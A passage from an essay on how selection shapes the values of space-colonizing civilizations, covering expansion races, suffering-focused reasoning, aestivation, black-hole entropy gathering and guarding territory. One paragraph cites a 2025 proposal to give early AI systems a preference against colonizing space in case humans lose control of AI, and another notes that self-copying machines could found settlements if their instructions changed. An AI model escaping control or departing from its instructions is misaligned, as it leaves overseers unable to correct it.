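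Selection also happens between civilizations from different planets, since those with more expansionist values get more territory. Buhler expects this to matter much less than selection within a civilization, where far more variation is possible, unless civilizations end that internal selection by fixing their values early. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some distributions of values or power may become effectively permanent within our lifetimes, perhaps before any probe leaves for another star.

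Selection between civilizations looks fairly weak under Olson's rule, in which a type's territory is proportional to how common it is times the cube of its speed. Suppose one civilization in ten ignores suffering and expands at 0.99*c*, while the other nine are careful and expand at 0.8*c*. The civilizations that ignore suffering then get 17% of the territory. If the speeds are 0.99995*c* and 0.995*c*, they get 10.1%. A reader of Buhler's made the same objection without numbers, pointing out that good enough propulsion would let even slightly expansionist civilizations spread at nearly the speed of light.

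The objection doesn't work for rivals from the same star. A probe sent to Andromeda at 0.995*c* arrives more than 12,000 years after one sent at 0.99995*c*, so the careful group would lose almost every galaxy.

Another reader doubted that selection within a civilization would be strong, because strong selection requires many different agents to compete for a long time, with the winners gaining influence or reproducing. The reader's main example was the contest to control advanced AI, where the people involved seem more acquisitive than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that selection is weak now because the race for space hasn't started.

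A commenter on the Denmark and France essay argued that a civilization cannot spend the same surplus on both expansion and internal competition. If so, internal competition fierce enough to eliminate concern for suffering would also slow a civilization's expansion relative to its neighbours.

Readers of Buhler's main essay also argued about whether selection makes values alike. One pointed out that evolution has produced very varied results even under strong pressure. Charlie Guthmann answered that a person shown a picture of a rainforest could not guess which species live there but could guess that they are selfish. His reply seems fair, since Buhler's claim concerns only one trait, which colonists could lose while differing in every other way.

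Some views of what selection rewards are more hopeful. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that cooperation should increase because extra resources bring less and less benefit, so an agent loses little by giving or trading them away. This argument fits a settled interior better than a frontier where every star is still worth winning. Another commenter cited the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that only open societies can keep making discoveries and that they also make moral progress. Openness could help a civilization develop good probes, but it gives no advantage in a race between colonists whose technology has stopped improving.

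*The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) describes a series of nearly winner-take-all contests, starting with the chemistry of life and ending with the few people who have the most influence over advanced AI. It argues that each contest narrows the range of values that could shape a spacefaring civilization. It does not estimate how strong this selection is at any stage, and it leaves out the opposing arguments.

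### Taking territory before someone crueller does

Concern for suffering can give colonists a reason to hurry as well as a reason to slow down, because nobody else can create suffering in a system that they reach first and hold. Buhler mentions this in a footnote, citing Vinding and a co-author, Baumann, but replies that causing suffering seems far easier than reducing the suffering that other civilizations cause, so expansion would still increase the danger overall.

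That reply is convincing about rescuing victims from a neighbour's territory, but less convincing about empty systems, where there is nothing to undo. Arriving first may be the only way to prevent suffering there, because distance would protect a colony of torturers. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg explains that distance makes people safer, because someone on Mars has months to move out of the way of a missile.

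Suppose the colonists' expansion would cause *h* units of suffering per system, and that aliens would otherwise take a share *q* of those systems and cause *b* units of suffering in each. Colonists who want to minimize total suffering should expand if *h* < *qb*. With Finnveden's estimate of 64% for *q*, their expansion must cause less than 64% as much suffering per system as the aliens' would. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* uses an estimate of at least 84%, based on the assumption that our choices are evidence of what exact copies of us elsewhere will choose. If no aliens would take any of the systems, *q* is zero, and any suffering the expansion would cause is a reason not to expand.

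Other colonists care more about the suffering they cause than about the suffering they fail to prevent. Buhler expects many people who worry about suffering to think this way. If they count the harm they cause *k* times as heavily, they should expand only if *kh* < *qb*. The table uses *h* = 1 and *q* = 0.64.

| Suffering per system in the aliens' use | Minimize the total (*k* = 1) | Count own harm ten times (*k* = 10) | Never cause any |
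| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 10 | Expand | Stay | Stay |
| 100 | Expand | Expand | Stay |

If the colonists find a way to expand without causing any suffering, an absolute rule against causing it permits them to expand but gives them no reason to. They have a reason only if their goal includes preventing suffering caused by others.

Colonists who want only to keep others out don't need to settle anyone. Guthmann suggested military self-copying probes, similar to Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, that would secure territory without adding sentient beings to it. These colonists would also be unusually hard to beat, because they have no use for the matter they hold and a burned galaxy contains no victims. In the extended version of Dai's model, they would burn as much as Locusts, as long as the burning hurt nobody. Buhler expects selection to work most strongly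 against those who care most about suffering, but that may be wrong for colonists who care about nothing else and expect cruel rivals. Colonists who also want happy lives have more to lose by burning.

Will Aldred extended this reasoning in a comment on Buhler's essay, suggesting that civilizations that care most about suffering might trigger vacuum decay, which no rival could stop. They would in that sense win the competition by destroying everything, including themselves. Buhler replied that selection for such values seems more complicated and fragile. The fastest expanders would also be the most likely to survive, because the expansion of space would keep the decay from reaching colonists who were far enough away when it began. Aldred thought these civilizations might instead cooperate with others and trigger decay only as often as their share of all values justified. Colonists with a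 rule against causing harm could not use vacuum decay if it would kill anyone.

Colonists who want to prevent suffering can also be threatened by the neighbours they meet. Maxime Riché pointed out that if colonists who care about suffering end up with few resources, there may be fewer conflicts that lead to it. Buhler agreed that this could happen if most colonists were indifferent to suffering, but noted that it would not reduce suffering caused by accident or as a by-product of other activities. If some colonists came to value suffering, every kind of suffering would become more likely.

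It is hard to say whether humans would cause less suffering than the aliens they kept out. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, but minds modelled on ours might also suffer more, at least in ways we would recognize. In an online discussion, one negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, estimated a roughly 65% chance that colonization from Earth would be bad overall. Their main reason for thinking it might be good was that it could keep aliens from colonizing the same space. Buhler doubts that we will ever have good enough evidence to say whether our influence on alien civilizations makes the future better or worse.

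The 2025 essay also suggests a precaution in case humans lose control of AI. Developers could give early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, and remove it once they knew the systems would accept correction. This would stop a cruel system from spreading, but it would also leave these systems unable to keep anyone else out of space.

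## What settled systems are used for

Colonists who want only to keep others out can take a galaxy and then do nothing with it. The Eudaimonians, who want happy lives, can also leave their galaxies idle until the race ends, as Shulman proposed. When colonists can wait like this, their plans for the territory don't affect how they compete for it. Other plans affect which galaxies are worth reaching, how much to burn on the way, and whether a rival would be more useful as a partner.

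### Saving energy for a colder universe

The physics of computing may give colonists a reason to leave resources unused for a very long time. Computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the same energy can erase more bits in a colder universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the radiation filling space, now at about 3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), will reach its final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing. They call this waiting aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers, and suggest that it could explain why we see no aliens.

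With a factor that large, waiting can substitute for expanding. The mass of the Earth, used late, would power more computing than the whole observable universe used now. A civilization that wanted a fixed number of digits of pi could stay home and wait, though it would risk losing its home to a civilization that had expanded.

Nobody could get the full factor in practice, because heat escapes so slowly at the final temperature that each erased bit would require a pause of 100 quadrillion years. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to compute at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which space will reach in about 270 billion years, for a gain of roughly 300 million times. If a civilization discounts the future by more than about one part in 20 billion per year, even a factor of 10³⁰ isn't worth a wait of 1.4 trillion years. It could avoid this problem by pausing its minds so that the wait felt instant,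 but pausing wouldn't help against an equal yearly risk of losing everything it had saved.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait yet. The calculation assumes that the entropy, or disorder, from erased bits has to go into the sky. But a civilization with a hot body and a cold one can run a heat engine between them to power the erasing, and put the entropy into the cold body. It can continue until the two reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it erases doesn't depend on how cold the sky is. The civilization uses up negentropy, the difference between the entropy its matter has and the most that matter could hold. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any date.

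On this account, waiting helps only once a civilization has taken all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. The sky is then the only colder thing left, and waiting for it to cool makes an enormous difference. In suitable units, a store of heat ten times as warm as the sky can be used to erase 6.7 bits, and one a million times as warm can be used to erase about a million. Even then, a civilization could enclose some of the sky's radiation and use it as another cold body, if it could find more matter for the walls. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling of the universe as another reason to take as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless.

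I think the reply defeats the claim that colonists should wait now, but not the weaker claim that they should avoid waste. Heat that escapes into today's sky cannot be recovered, and computers lose less energy to friction when they take each step slowly. The reply also applies beyond computing, since friction limits a galaxy-sized art project in the same way.

For colonists who always want more, the dispute hardly matters at launch. They should claim as many galaxies as they can, as fast as they can, whether they use them now or in a trillion years. They should still not burn a galaxy to gain less than one, because any benefit from waiting applies equally to the galaxy they burn and any they gain. The dispute matters more for colonists with limited goals, who can wait instead of expanding if Sandberg and colleagues are right, but may need the extra matter if Bennett and colleagues are right.

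Savers would also leave machines behind to stop latecomers, or impatient members of their own civilization, from using the saved resources early. The machines would need backups, but adding copies at a very slow, logarithmic rate would give the system some chance of lasting indefinitely.

### Gathering mass into one black hole

Black holes are another place to put waste entropy. Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, pointed out that a black hole with the mass of the Sun is less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Colonists could point their radiators at it and run their computers far below the temperature of the sky. Hanson objected that the cold saves nothing, for much the same reason he later gave with Bennett and Riedel, and Dai came to accept the correction. But Hanson agreed that advanced civilizations would want black holes, because the entropy a black hole can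 hold grows with the square of its mass, while for ordinary matter it grows only in proportion to mass.

*A Review of Macroscopic Motion in Thermodynamic Equilibrium* (2017) gives the entropy of a solar-mass black hole as 1.45 × 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin, more than ten billion billion times that of the Sun. It also describes an observed merger in which black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses formed one of 62. The merger radiated away three solar masses, but total entropy still rose by about 80%, because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass and 62² is that much larger than 36² + 29².

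Suppose a civilization wants to compute as much as possible, and its only limit is where to put the entropy. If it turns ten equal galaxies into ten separate black holes, it has ten units of capacity. If it combines them into one black hole, it has a hundred. A galaxy that would provide one unit as a separate black hole adds 2,001 units when merged into a black hole that already contains a thousand galaxies.

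This changes which galaxies are worth taking. Suppose a tenth of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies lie in clusters of a thousand and the rest are isolated. If colonists can combine galaxies only within a cluster, the clusters provide 99% of the capacity. Gatherers could ignore nine tenths of the galaxies and lose only 1% of their capacity, while colonists who use each galaxy where it is would lose 90%. Gatherers also need the whole of each cluster. If a rival holds 30% of one, the remaining 70% provides only 49% of the cluster's full capacity. Gatherers should therefore send more probes to fewer places.

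One large black hole also absorbs heat faster than many small ones with the same total mass. Hanson worried that heat would flow into such cold objects very slowly, so Dai calculated some rates. A solar-mass black hole inside a shell at 1 kelvin absorbs only 6.2 watts. One with the mass of the Milky Way absorbs 6.2 × 10²⁰ watts, even with the shell at 0.1 kelvin. A trillion solar-mass black holes inside shells at 0.1 kelvin would together absorb about a trillionth as much.

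Gatherers have an unusually strong reason to merge with a rival. In Dai's contest for Galaxy 2, ordinary colonists finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each if they race and 1 each, a third more, if they agree not to. For gatherers, 0.75 of a galaxy in one black hole is worth 0.75², or 0.56. If two gatherers pooled both galaxies without burning anything, the combined black hole would be worth 4, or 2 each, 3.6 times what each gets by racing. They don't need to share a final goal, as long as both need somewhere to put entropy.

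Unequal partners would have to agree on a split. If one brings 60% of the mass and the other 40%, their shares are worth 0.36 and 0.16 separately and 1 combined. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, gives each partner the average of what it adds by joining first and by joining second. The partners would get 0.6 and 0.4, the same as their shares of the mass.

If the gatherers and the Eudaimonians can't agree, the gatherers make dangerous neighbours because they have more reason to gamble. A bet with even odds of doubling their mass or losing all of it doubles their expected value, while the Eudaimonians would gain nothing from it on average.

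The square law gives an upper limit that would take a long time to reach. Hanson has doubted that the gains from moving mass together would come soon enough to affect the frontier. Black holes also eventually stop being the coldest place available. *Life under a black sun* (2016) describes inhabitants who take energy from a warm sky and send waste heat into a black hole. This works until the sky becomes colder than the black hole, which happens in about 520 billion years for a black hole of a billion solar masses.

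### Bringing resources home

A government that can't rule a distant colony may prefer not to found one. It could instead send machines that can't start a society of their own to mine other systems and ship the resources back. Transport would use up part of the cargo, but the government might accept that loss to control how the rest is used. The case for sending machines instead of colonists is weaker if colonists can fix their values in advance, or if a nightwatchman, the AI guard that Forethought proposed, can enforce the law on the spot. The government also has to trust the machines, because one that can take apart a star system and copy itself could probably found a settlement if its instructions changed.

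Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much contact is possible. If colonists travel at a fraction *v* of light speed and then exchange *n* messages with home, one after another, the farthest they can be is

*R*ₙ = *vR*/(1 + *vn*),

where *R* is about 16.6 billion light-years. The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group could exchange about 2,770 messages with us before the expansion of space ended contact, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster about 70. The region from which settlers can never report home, which Ord also described, makes up seven eighths of the territory if colonists travel at nearly the speed of light.

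Those seven eighths are worthless to an agent that cares only about its home. Bostrom expected such an agent to keep expanding, but Olson replies that it should stop where nothing can come back. Speed also matters less to such an agent. Near light speed, travelling 1% faster adds about 3% to the volume that colonists can settle, but only 1.5% to the volume from which they can still signal home.

Moving matter is much harder than sending messages. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, imagines a civilization that surrounds stars with collectors and uses their own light to propel them back to it, though he doesn't specify the engine. If all its light were converted into kinetic energy, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed in a billion years. Low-mass stars produce too little power to overcome the expansion of space, and high-mass stars burn out on the way, so the best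 targets have between 0.2 and 1 solar masses. At a top speed of 10% of light speed, the civilization could collect stars from up to about 210 million light-years away, a region only about two millionths of the reachable volume. In 30 billion years, the Local Group would then have several thousand times as much starlight as it otherwise would.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that we know of no technology for moving stars and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. It recommends instead moving the civilization to a rich galaxy cluster such as Virgo or Coma, where gravity already holds a large supply of matter together. Colonists can't count on gravity to collect much more. *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* finds that the mass in such structures will stop changing in about 30 billion years.

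Colonists could bring matter home from much farther away if they could turn any of it into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate a maximum distance of 8.2 billion light-years. By their formula, about 42% of the mass within that distance would get home, and the rest would be used as fuel. That is 7.7% of all the mass they could reach, since nothing farther out could be brought back. The estimate ignores the fuel needed to stop, and the amount brought home would be about a hundred times smaller if gas and dark matter couldn't serve as fuel.

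The Eudaimonians should never bring matter home, since happy people can live where it already is. Gatherers, however, could benefit greatly from doing so. On the same figures, the mass within 8.2 billion light-years equals about 6,400 superclusters, of which about 2,700 would get home. If each of the 6,400 becomes its own black hole, the total capacity is 6,400 units. If the 2,700 that get home are combined into one black hole, its capacity is about 7.3 million units. Gatherers would therefore burn more than half of the matter in that region even without rivals, and an astronomer who saw the burning might mistake it for a sign of competition.

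### Leaving systems alone

Some colonists might value stars and planets as they are, even lifeless ones. They would need guards to protect them, but self-copying probes build their copies out of what the colonists want to preserve. The strictest preservers would therefore have to launch every guard from home, and Sandberg's figures suggest that they could. But they couldn't pool the resources of nearby stars to go faster, or stop on the way to regain speed, so at half the speed of light they would lose most of the volume they could otherwise reach. Preservers willing to give up one system in each galaxy would avoid these problems and lose only about one system in 500 billion.

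Other colonists need only a guarantee that nobody else will use a system. At first their guards would look just like the preservers', but these colonists could also burn everything useful in a system, after which it would need no guard. Preservers would count a burned system as a loss, so they have to guard the unburned ones for as long as anyone might arrive. The expansion of space helps both, because it eventually makes travel between groups of galaxies impossible, though not travel between the stars of one galaxy.

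Colonists may also leave systems alone because they have no use for them. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* predicts that this will be common because of diminishing returns. Suppose a civilization values every tenfold increase in its number of stars equally. One galaxy is worth about 12 units to it, and the whole reachable universe only 22. It would risk its galaxy for a chance at all the others only if its odds of winning were better than even. It might send a few probes as a precaution, but it would gain little from a race and should be willing to sell most of its claims at a low price.

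### Taking first and deciding later

Suppose a civilization with no rivals sends probes to claim every reachable galaxy and wait, then chooses a use for the galaxies a million years later. If it decides to save energy or create happy lives, it has lost almost nothing. If it wants to bring matter home, about 0.02% of what it could have brought back is now out of range, and it loses even less if it instead combines galaxies within clusters. If it cares only about its home, it has wasted the probes it sent beyond the point of no return, but they took very few resources. Preservers lose the systems that the probes have already mined, and the strictest of them are the only agents that would have needed a different launch.

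Sandberg and colleagues recommend something similar for a civilization that is unsure of its own values. Such a civilization may be unable to change its plan once the colonies have left, so the plan should leave room for more than one theory of what is good.

A civilization with a rival has to decide how much matter to burn before it knows how it will use what it wins. The table applies Dai's contest to opponents who plan to use their winnings in the same way and who each start with half of Galaxy 1. For colonists who bring matter home, it assumes that Galaxy 2 is so far away that 58% of its matter is used as fuel.

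| Planned use of Galaxy 2 | Each side burns |
| --- | --- |
| Use it where it is, now or later | 0.25 |
| Bring it home | 0.105 |
| Gather both galaxies into one black hole | 0.25, or nothing if they merge |
| Keep others from using it | 0.5 |

The last row describes colonists who do not value the matter they already have. An undecided civilization has to either give its probes one of these numbers at launch or make them wait for instructions while its rival's probes go ahead.
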